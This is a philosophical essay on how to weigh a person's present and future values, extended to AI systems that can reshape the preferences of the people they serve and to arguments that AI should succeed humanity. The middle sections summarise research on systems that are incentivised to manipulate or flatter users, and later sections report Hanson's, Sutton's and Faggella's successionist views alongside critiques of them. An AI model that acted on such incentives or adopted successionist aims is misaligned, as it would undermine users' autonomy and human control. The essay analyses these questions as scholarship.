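Parfit's present-aim theory holds that a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the aims he has now, so the young man should sign. Brian Hedden reaches a similar result in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), where he defends time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for someone at a given time depends only on his state of mind then. What he expects to want later matters in the same way as what he expects other people to want. The young man may care about the middle-aged landowner's wishes, as he may care about a neighbour's, but rationality alone doesn't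 require it.

Parfit supports giving priority to present values with an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he had to give those future values equal weight, he should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative older self. Parfit thinks equal weighting would be irrational, because the young man would be counting what he considers worthless as much as what he considers worthwhile. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because if he thinks that some particular later view will be better justified, he has in effect already adopted it.

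Parfit takes seriously the doubt that it may be arrogant to assume one is more likely to be right now than at other times. But it may be equally arrogant to assume that one is more likely to be right than other people. Someone moved by this doubt should consult every well-informed person he considers as likely to be right as himself, of whom his older self is only one. Parfit is torn over whether to accept the doubt, but he thinks neither answer supports giving equal weight to all of one's own values at different times and none to anyone else's.

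His argument covers only desires that rest on value judgements, so it doesn't show what someone should do about a taste for swimming that he expects to lose.

Under a second rule, a person judges each option by the values they will have if they choose it. The Russian expects his ideals to fade whether or not he signs, so under this rule he should keep the land, as his middle-aged self would want.

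A third rule gives every time in a life equal weight. Phillip Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) defines a person's timeless utility for a possible life as the average of the scores he gives it at every moment from birth to death. Bricker offers this as an account of prudence and doesn't claim that prudence is always rational. He uses an average because a sum can rank a longer life above a shorter one that the person has always preferred. For example, a man with incurable cancer can die now, at 50, or live one more year in a condition that he has always thought not worth living through. At every age he scores the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The sums are 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter, so if scores were added, prudence would require him to live through the year. The averages are 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter, which matches his preference.

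If every time counts equally, values that a person has given up also count. Parfit wanted to be a poet from the age of 7 until he was 24, and he wanted this even if he later lost interest. He finds it hard to believe that this gives him a strong reason to write poems now. Jonathan Baron suggests a test in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility* (1996). Most desires carry an unstated "unless I change my mind", and a past desire still counts only if the person would have limited his later freedom to protect it. Baron doubts that the young Parfit would have done so. The young Russian did limit his later freedom, so his wish passes the test, although Baron would count the older man's wishes as well.

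Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a weighted average, which includes the other rules as special cases:

U(o) = α₁u₁(o) + α₂u₂(o) + … + αₙuₙ(o)

Here o is an outcome, and each u is the utility function that one of the person's past, present or future selves has if o comes about. The weights α are non-negative and sum to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person maximises the expected value of U.

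Suppose the young Russian scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while his older self scores giving it away at 2 and keeping it at 8. Suppose also that he will be a socialist for 15 years of his adult life and hold a landowner's values for 30. The rules give the following results for these invented figures.

| Rule | Weight on the young man | Giving the land | Keeping the land | Choice |
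|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present values only | 1 | 10 | 0 | Gives |
| Weighted average, split evenly | 1/2 | 6 | 4 | Gives |
| Equal weight for every adult year | 1/3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | Keeps |
| Values he will have afterwards | 0 | 2 | 8 | Keeps |

He should give the land away whenever the weight given to the young man's values is above 3/8. Under Bricker's rule, the young man may also have a way out of the conflict. If he can keep his ideals alive, perhaps by staying among socialists, giving the land away will score 10 at every age.

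### Weights and units

The table depends on the weights, and somebody has to choose them. If the young man may choose, he can put all the weight on his present self, which turns the weighted average into the present-aim theory. His older self could put it all on the older self instead. Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to this problem, including whether a person may give less weight to more distant selves and whether past selves who made sacrifices have a claim on the present one.

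It also depends on a common scale, since the units of each self's utility function are arbitrary. If the older man's scores were ten times as large, giving the land would score 15 with an even split and keeping it would score 40, so the choice would reverse. The zero-one rule, a proposal that Pettigrew examines, assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to the best. If giving and keeping were the only two outcomes, an even split would then produce a tie. The rule treats both selves alike, but it erases any difference in how much they care. Bricker assumes that such comparisons make sense, and he points out that a person can vary as much over one life as between the lives he might have led.

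Perhaps no single set of weights suits every kind of value. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a 2014 post on the blog M-Phi, compares three choices about events twenty years away:

- You can pay £100 to join the waiting list for a Disney water park that you would love now but will dislike by the time you get in.
- You can set your country's future immigration policy. You are liberal now but expect to become illiberal.
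- You can accept your dream job on the other side of the world, which will end a friendship that you value now and will value even more by then.

Most people would probably agree with the post that you should follow your future taste about the water park and your present convictions about immigration. The choice about the friendship is less clear. To explain the difference, the post treats utility as the sum of three parts. Things you consider objectively valuable count only as you judge them now. Things you value having in your life, even when they aren't happening, count as you judge them at every moment from now on. Passing experiences count as you judge them when you have them.

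The Russian's socialism is a moral conviction, so under this formula he should sign. The formula gives him a principled reason to put all the weight on the present, which the choice of weights alone could not provide. But the young man still has to sort his values into the three parts, and he has to use his present values to do it. A middle-aged man who thinks of his youthful politics as a fashion would put them in a different part.

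### When the choice decides who will judge it

The Russian's values will change whatever he does, but in other cases the choice itself determines which values a person will have. Pettigrew's character Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. With her present values she would find police work frustrating, but if she took the job she would come to value conformity more, and police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now.

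Suppose she now scores conservation at 8 and police work at 3, but would score police work at 8.5 after years in the force. Conservation work would leave her values as they are, so its score stays at 8. If she used only the values she would have after each career, she would join the police for a gain of half a point. If she weighted her present and future values equally, police work would score 5.75. It wins only if her present values get less than 1/11 of the weight. The weighted average therefore allows a person to choose a life that will change her, but it takes a large gain to outweigh strong present reluctance.

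Bricker noticed that the advice to satisfy one's preferences as well as possible has two meanings when those preferences depend on what one chooses. U_w(w′) is the timeless score that the person who lives life w gives to life w′.

- Analysis 1: life w is prudent if U_w(w) ≥ U_w(w′) for every available life w′. The person who lives it prefers it to the alternatives.
- Analysis 2: life w is prudent if U_w(w) ≥ U_w′(w′) for every available life w′. The person who lives it is at least as satisfied with it as he would have been with any other life, had he lived that one.

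He rejects Analysis 1 by imagining a pill that would make someone the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave would be miserable, but the pill would make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened. His life would pass the first analysis just because he preferred it to every alternative, but it would fail the second because he would have been more satisfied had he refused the pill.

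Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers a man who knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries, and to be married if he stays single. A rule that permits only choices he will endorse would forbid both. If he would instead endorse whichever he chose, the rule would permit both and give him no guidance. Bykvist holds that how someone would feel about a life he doesn't lead is irrelevant. If the man would score marriage at 6 once married, and single life at 3 if he stayed single, he should marry, even though he will then wish that he hadn't.

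Bricker's second analysis gives the same answer, and both analyses need a common scale for comparing people who will never exist in the same world. The second also seems to recommend a complacency pill, which would leave the taker delighted with any life at all, because he would be more satisfied than he could be without it. This result is unwelcome, and it resembles the hedonistic gardener's rule, which recommended values that anything would satisfy. Bricker replies that so sharp a break in a person's preferences is close to death, and that the satisfied person would no longer be the one who took the pill. That may be true, but Bricker also thinks that a philosopher who hates the countryside should move to Wyoming if living there would make him love it. The sharpness of the break alone would not easily distinguish that move from a complacency pill taken gradually over thirty years.

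Bricker also rejects letting all the possible versions of a person judge each life, even though most of them would presumably condemn the pill. For every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he sees no reason to care what those versions would think of his life.

### What someone can know about her later values

All of these rules except the present-aim theory require information about future selves, and L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often can't get it. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what a person values. Having a child may be both. The prospective parent doesn't know what parenthood will be like for her, and her preferences will be different once she finds out.

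Pettigrew writes that he has been unable to decide for more than a decade whether to adopt a child. He values time with his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more.

The M-Phi post treats future utilities like other unknown facts. Someone can assign probabilities to the ways she might come to value parenthood, perhaps by observing other parents, and calculate the expected value as usual. Paul objects that a person who makes such a decision from statistics about others is not choosing authentically, from her own point of view. She suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. This keeps the choice personal, but the desire for discovery is itself a present value, and it gives no reason to prefer one unknown life to another.

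### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often settle such questions by predicting that they will be glad they made a particular choice. Elizabeth Harman examines this reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), using the example of a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant, among others. In Pettigrew's simpler version, Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try now or in three months. She has a virus that will be gone in three months, but a child conceived now would have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she conceives now, she will almost certainly love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy one she could have had by waiting.

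Deborah can truthfully predict that if she doesn't wait to have a child, she will be glad she didn't, yet she plainly should wait. Harman doesn't think the later gladness must be a mistake or self-deception. A mother can reasonably prefer that the child she loves exists, even if another choice would have been better. But her reason is her attachment to that child, which exists only because of the choice. Deborah has no such child to love now, so she can't use that reason to justify not waiting.

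Later gladness is better evidence when it comes from learning something that was already true. Someone who expects to be glad she moved to a new city because the people there are kind is predicting a fact that bears on her decision now. Gladness is also poor evidence when the person would have been glad whatever she chose, as Deborah would be if she waited.

The same distinction applies to the Russian. Suppose at fifty he is glad to have kept his land because his children grew up on it and he loves the house. This is understandable, but it would not show that his younger self was wrong about the peasants. If he is instead glad because he has learned that the land would have gone to a corrupt official, his younger self would have wanted to know that too.

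### A helper that can change the person it helps

The wife could only keep or break a promise, but a helper with more influence could change the husband's ideals until he no longer minded what she did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem. Systems that learn what people want usually treat preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead model the person as having a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both the world and θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

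In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob would now hate to become one, and would score the first step of showing him the theories at −100. Once converted, he would score each further step at 100. The table lists eight objectives that designers might give the system, and what it should do under each if Bob starts out unconverted.

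| Objective | Whose evaluations count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Converted if there are at least three steps | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, for every step | Converted even if there is only one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start, for every step | Left alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
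| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Rules out improving on how he would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his values develop | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for this step only | Left alone | Can still favour influence with quick rewards |
| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Requires a contested value judgement |
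| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without scoring worse under another. This protects every possible self but also gives each one a veto. A helper could do little about the estate if the young Russian and the landowner both had a veto over it.

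A system that scores outcomes by a person's starting values can still change those values. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a character based on Parfit's would-be poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, whether or not it makes him happy, but he never pursues it. A system that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet. His values will then change, and he will dislike the life and score each further step in it at −10. The system will keep him writing anyway, because it still scores by his original values.

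Changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to manipulate people slowly, but it may choose clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them afterwards. A system that plans further ahead can predict the disappointment, but it can also predict that Bob will be easy to please once converted. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of values, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change if the average real-time reward available after it is higher than any available without it.

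These incentives may already exist in ordinary products. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. Chatbot training in which people compare finished answers resembles final reward, since it may favour any answer that wins people over by the end, including through flattery. The resemblance is approximate, and the paper's examples are small constructed models rather than observations of users.

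The scores don't determine which objective is right, and this is the most important result for the Russian's problem. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves the rest. The scores could be the same, yet most people would now want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate. Their framework also has no direct way to express a preference about how one's values should change, the kind of preference the young Russian was trying to explain to his wife.

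### What has been learned since

Later work has tried to supply that judgement. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which answers an AI system should follow when a person's answers to moral questions vary over time. It recommends looking at why the answers changed. The system may do well to follow her later answers if she has thought more carefully about the information, but it might do better to ignore a change that came from not deliberating over all the information. This agrees with Harman's reason for discounting some kinds of gladness. However, a system that has only the answers can't tell the two kinds of change apart.

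*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people may form some preferences while using a system. The system then helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy, and there may be no earlier preference for it to match.

Experiments suggest that such influence does occur. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), some participants talked to a chatbot that tried to make their moral judgements stricter or more lenient. The researchers compared them with a control group at three points in time and report that the shifts went in the intended direction and persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. The difference in duration need not be a contradiction, because the first study measured judgements of wrongdoing and the second measured broad priorities.

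*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers criteria for deciding when a conversation with an AI system has distorted a user's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user reflects on the system's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents her values. Helping her articulate values she already held doesn't count either. Requiring reflection is sensible, and it would exclude the complacency pill. Requiring that the new view feel authentic excludes much less, because a fully successful manipulator would produce that feeling too. The middle-aged Russian presumably feels that his new opinions are authentic, so his wife would learn little by asking him.

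## Judging worlds whose inhabitants approve of them

The Russian's wife had known the young man, so she could weigh what he had said against what his older self said. In the distant future there may be nobody left to speak for the people of today. A civilisation of machines, or of our remote descendants, might have lasted a million years. Its members know their history and argue freely. They understand what people in the twenty-first century cared about, find it about as compelling as we find the honour code of a Bronze Age raider, and are glad to be as they are. If someone today calls their world bad, it is hard to say whom it is bad for, because everyone who would have minded will be dead by then.

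The paperclip galaxy doesn't raise this difficulty, because it contains at most one mind that approves of it.

### Descendants with other values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that the future will have alien values with or without AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, and that they have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He also assumes that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, and some of them may be more powerful than we are while we are still alive.

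On this account, people who fear "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from ours, mostly fear something that would have happened anyway. Hanson admits that their worst scenario differs in some ways. In it, a single machine improves itself very suddenly, which he finds implausible, and one machine is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. In a gentler future, older minds might at least retire and live off their investments, though he says this is far from assured. The other difference is that parents make children from carbon while engineers make machines from metal and mathematics, and he doubts this can matter so much.

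Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), saying that future AIs are our descendants, not our rivals. He imagines someone who wants to forbid people to leave Earth because space is bigger and space people might one day kill everyone at home. He replies that no space people exist yet, so there aren't two sides to choose between, only different descendants one might have. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he insists that he means "descendant" literally, as anything you cause that resembles you and tends to cause more things like itself. By this definition, a novel that leads others to write similar novels is its author's descendant. A kicked pebble that knocks another along is also a descendant, though not a very valuable one.

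People can't work out what to care about from a definition this broad. One reader objected that using the same word for machines and grandchildren doesn't make people feel about machines as they do about their grandchildren. Hanson answers that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even strange ones, so fighting them is a "huge evolutionary mistake". But using contraception is also an evolutionary mistake, and few people who use it regret it.

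Hanson's other argument, which doesn't depend on evolution's approval, is in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence. As he paraphrases them, we can tell little from a mind's training about what it will want later, and few possible minds are joyful or valuable, so powerful AIs will probably kill us and create little of value. He replies that this would "prove way too much", because culture and selection will change our human descendants too, and by the same reasoning we would have to condemn any large population of changed descendants. He also doubts the premises, since joy may be common among minds, training may predict something about what a mind will want, and people may have a long time to reward or correct what AIs do.

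This is a good objection to anyone who relies only on the general claim that changed minds want unpredictable things. It is weaker against someone who thinks human bodies and brains limit how far human values can drift. Hanson thinks culture makes us nearly as pliable as machines, a factual claim that he and his critics could both be wrong about.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, asks what would follow if Hanson were right about the facts. Suppose that even without AI, future humans would create a world that we would find worthless or horrifying after full reflection. That seems to be a reason to want more influence over the future rather than to worry less about AI.

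Hanson points out that his readers are glad the ancient Greeks did not make later generations more Greek. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone, with almost any values, is glad that someone with different values does not exist in their place. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had not interfered to make their values more like ours. Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad they had not interfered. If someone could have brought Aristotle to see that slavery is wrong, then a Greek plan to preserve slavery forever would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. But this argument gives Hanson little support, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

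Carlsmith also distinguishes influencing who will exist from brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, someone could divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Doing so would not tamper with Sally's mind, because she would never have existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the unease.

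### People who want a successor

Some people would welcome the machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he thinks succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable. His reasons are that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. It seems to him that people can choose whether to be horrified by this or to regard AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them. He warns against feeling entitled because humans were here first, and calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one wants.

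Patel answered that the Nazis were humans too, so kinship is no reason to be comfortable about who takes over. He compared AIs to children, who should be raised to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but whose careers should not be planned for them. Sutton replied that any change should be voluntary. If he means this strictly, the requirement rules out a succession that people alive at the time refuse, and it applies one of his present values to a future he has asked others not to direct.

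Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told a symposium in New York that humanity is like a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and may not be its best carrier. People could tie their moral hopes forever to human chromosomes, he said, "or we could ask the cosmic questions". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him as saying that opposable thumbs will not be "the eternal locus of all moral value and volition". A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with" human extinction "on the cosmic level", because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

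Elon Musk once argued against Larry Page about whether machines should replace our species, but in October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, although his post doesn't mention what should happen to humans afterwards. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that the term "AI successionism" hides a larger group who also want posthumans to take over but want to become those posthumans themselves.

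*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why such ideas appeal to people who build AI. Someone who works on a technology she considers dangerous will want a story in which she is a hero and the future is good. This motive gives believers a reason to check their arguments, as Woolman's slaveholding hosts had reason to check theirs, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad.

Faggella wants a successor that carries consciousness and new kinds of value, and would presumably be disappointed by a machine that carried neither. So he judges future worlds by his present values, as the speaker does, rather than deferring to whatever values the future turns out to have. He and the speaker disagree about which worlds are good. Sutton comes closer to deferring when he asks people not to dictate the future, though he too thinks they should try to make it good.

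### Giving approval a weight

The speaker's current utility function can count the approval of a world's inhabitants as one good thing among others. Let P be the score she gives a world by the rest of her present values, and A the score its inhabitants give it, both out of 100. If w is the weight she gives to approval, between 0 and 1, then

Score = (1 − w) × P + w × A

Suppose she is comparing two worlds. In one, the people of a strange but free culture raise their children in common, feel no special tie to their parents, and devote themselves to an art form that she finds tedious. They can argue, leave, and change their minds. She scores this world at 40, and its inhabitants score it at 90. In the other, engineers have made minds that are satisfied with whatever happens to them, and very little happens to them. She scores this world at 0, and its inhabitants score it at 100.

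| Weight on approval (w) | Strange free culture | Minds built to approve | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | Free culture |
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 | Free culture |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 85 | 90 | Built minds |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | Built minds |

The free culture scores 40 + 50w and the built minds score 100w, so the built minds score higher only when w, the weight she gives to the inhabitants' approval, is above 0.8. If she gives their approval as much weight as all her other values together, she still prefers the free culture by 65 to 50.

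The facts about these two worlds don't determine w. She has to set it using her present values, just as the young Russian had to set the weights between his present and future selves. Even a weight of 1 would be her own choice. She can't avoid the choice by asking the inhabitants, because the built minds would be satisfied with any weight she picked.

### Approval that comes too easily

Most people would not treat the inhabitants' approval as decisive, because they know how easily circumstances can produce it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the fox's wants count, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, and he asks how satisfying people's wants could be the measure of justice when an unjust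 situation may have shaped those wants.

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they did not see their condition as something to complain about. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their lives unhealthy until a government programme gave them other lives to compare with their own, after which they demanded better conditions.

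In these cases, people stopped approving once they had more information or more options, which is a good reason to discount their earlier approval. But the built minds will never complain, however much they learn, and unlike the fox, they never wanted what they lack. A cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels, for example, wants to be eaten and recommends its shoulder to the diners. Steve Petersen, who defends creating robots that enjoy serving people, argues that their makers take nothing from them, since a robot with other desires would have been a different robot. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. They imagine a conscious space probe designed to want to fly into the sun, and argue that designers owe such a mind enough self-respect and freedom to question the desires it was given.

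Petersen may be right that nobody has harmed the built minds. Even so, their rating of 100 isn't good evidence about their world, because they would have given a prison camp 100 as well.

But approval can also matter if the built minds feel real pleasure, which may be worth something even though it carries no information. A speaker who cares about happiness would have to include that pleasure in P, and her score of 0 would then be too low. The zero makes sense only if the minds' satisfaction involves no feeling, or if she doesn't value feelings so detached from what is going on. People who think pleasure is the only good will reject her score, and they will also be judging by their present values.

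### Reasons to defer somewhat

People have often been wrong about lives they did not lead. Canadian and Australian officials took Indigenous children from their families, many of them sure they were rescuing the children from a worthless way of life. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), warns that the idea of adaptive preferences can make such errors worse. Many disabled people say they are glad to live as they do. If outsiders may dismiss this as adaptation because they think disability must be bad, no testimony could correct them. Outsiders need separate evidence that something has distorted the person's judgement.

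This record gives the speaker a reason to give some weight to the free culture's view of itself. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that its people understand something about their lives that she has missed, and that she too would score their world at 90 if she understood it. Her expected score is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65, the same as with equal weights. The built minds' approval gives her no reason to suspect that she has missed anything, so their world stays at 0. On this reading, w is the chance that the inhabitants are right and she is wrong, so it can be high for one world and near zero for another.

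Minds that already exist have a further claim to consideration, however good or bad their judgement is. Before the boulder hits a button, nobody can complain about being Sally or Bill. Once Sally exists, she has plans and perhaps feelings, and anyone who wants to destroy or rewrite her has to justify it to her. The speaker can consistently oppose both creating the built minds and killing them after somebody else has created them. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish making a mind from changing one. Carlsmith notes that present-day AI training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and that it raises much more serious worries about brainwashing than his boulder does.

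### Loyalty to one's own kind

Vox reporter Sigal Samuel rejects talk of value at a cosmic level. Value is "always value to someone", she writes, and "we're valuable to us". This would explain why people may care about people without appealing to cosmic value. The same argument applies to the machines, who would be valuable to themselves.

Bernard Williams defended a similar position in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought that people who worry that humans are insignificant to the universe make the same mistake as those who once put humans at the centre of creation, because both assume that the universe has a point of view. In his view, human concerns matter to human beings and need no other standing. Sutton's invitation to "take the point of view of the universe" is the kind of suggestion Williams opposed.

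Williams ends with a story about aliens who are wise, benevolent and fair. They conclude that things would go better if they took charge of the planet and perhaps removed us, and some humans are persuaded and want to help. Williams thinks the only question left to ask these people is "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer replied in 2009 that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to make doubters look like traitors. If loyalty needs no justification, then a white supremacist can claim to be on the side of white people. Williams had tried to block this comparison by pointing out that racists seldom offer "he's white" as their whole reason. They say that other races are less intelligent or less honest, which is false. By contrast, people openly offer "it's a human being" as a reason for pulling someone out of a river. But a racist could learn to be equally frank,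 and Williams's observation would then give us little to say to him.

Williams can still answer that loyalty to humans doesn't permit cruelty to everyone else, since humans also value concern for animals and strangers. But his argument justifies resisting a future world better than it justifies judging that world to be worse. A soldier may defend her country without believing that the world would be worse if it lost. Likewise, humans may refuse to be replaced by machines even if the machines' civilisation would be splendid.

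### A check for attachment to the present

The speaker may also have marked the free culture down just because it is unfamiliar. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, the test is to ask her whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she should explain why the present amount is about the best. If she can't, she may simply prefer things as they are. Their main example was intelligence. People who oppose raising it seldom want to lower it, and it would be surprising if the human average were ideal.

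Suppose the speaker took points off the free culture because its people feel no special tie to their parents. She can then consider a future in which family ties are much stronger than today's, so that adults need their grandparents' permission to marry or move away. If she would take points off for that too, she has to explain why ties of the present strength are best. Bostrom and Ord allow several sorts of answer, including the burdens and risks of making the change. But those don't count against a society that has lived happily with its arrangements for centuries. Family ties also vary considerably in strength between countries today, so she would have to explain why her own country's are ideal. If she can't, a score of 40 is probably too low.

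The test works less well on terminal values. The realistic gardener would object both to caring less about gardens and to caring so much about one rose that it neglected the rest, but it would be protecting its goal, not showing a bias towards the status quo. The speaker can use the test when she has another standard to apply, such as how the children's lives go under each arrangement. If she values family closeness for its own sake, and in just the degree she now does, failing the test only shows her what she values.

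### Whose values "ours" are

All this assumes that people today share a set of values to judge with. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* questions this by using the argument of "Value is Fragile" against its supporters. If a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would create a worthless world, perhaps a powerful human with slightly different values would too.

The argument relies on the idea that two utility functions can agree closely about ordinary situations but diverge when someone searches every possible arrangement of matter for the highest-scoring one. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share several stations before they split. Nearly every theory approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor. Pushed to extremes, one might recommend filling the universe with drugged rats, and another might recommend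 that everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering, read the same blogs and reason in much the same way. Yet the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' might be empty.

People's values might converge if everyone reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also notes that many people's values favour themselves or their families, so even two perfectly similar egoists would want different worlds. Still, he thinks a great many humans, if they had to choose the whole future, would choose one far better than a world full of paperclips.

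He suspects that much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with that much power. People have never had identical utility functions, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from gaining absolute power. But a balance of power isn't enough by itself. A world shared among machines that want staples and machines that want thumbtacks would hardly be better. A reader of the essay pointed out that population growth also adds people who don't share one's exact values, and that this doesn't seem to make it bad.

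Almost everyone alive would join the speaker in condemning the paperclip galaxy. But people would disagree about the free culture, and some would happily move there. When she calls that culture bad "by our values", she may be speaking for only some of us.

### How good such a future could be

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asks in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) which AIs would be good successors, meaning AIs we could reasonably hand the universe over to. He separates this from the question of which AIs deserve moral consideration. An AI might have feelings we ought to respect and still be a poor choice of successor.

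Christiano thinks many people expect to be happy with whatever our AI descendants do because they picture these AIs as children. He says it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe in pursuit of profit, or of some goal once connected with profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He considers neither comparison accurate and concludes that the question needs serious study. He also takes seriously an argument from cooperation, that we may have a reason to be generous to certain AIs if they would have been generous to minds like ours had our positions been reversed.

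Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a less comfortable reason for doubt in "Better Futures", a 2025 essay series from the research organisation Forethought. Even a "common-sense utopia", with abundance, freedom and very little suffering, could fall far short of the best future people could achieve if value depends on many factors multiplied together. A future would then have to do well at nearly all of them. Ten factors, each at 90% of its best level, would give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the best possible value. One factor near zero would bring the product close to zero, however good the rest were.

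Some moral views are easier to satisfy than others. Someone who thinks a single flourishing galaxy is almost as good as a billion would be nearly satisfied by many possible futures, while someone who thinks value keeps growing in proportion to resources would see most of those futures as largely wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would all converge on the right values by reflecting. They are more hopeful that people with different values could trade, since one group may care mostly about nearby planets and another about distant ones, but they worry that threats could destroy the gains from trade.

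One mistake they consider is a wrong view about digital minds. The free citizens of a rich civilisation might run enormous numbers of these minds, assume that they feel nothing, and score their own world at 90. If the minds do have feelings, most of the world's inhabitants have never given it a score.
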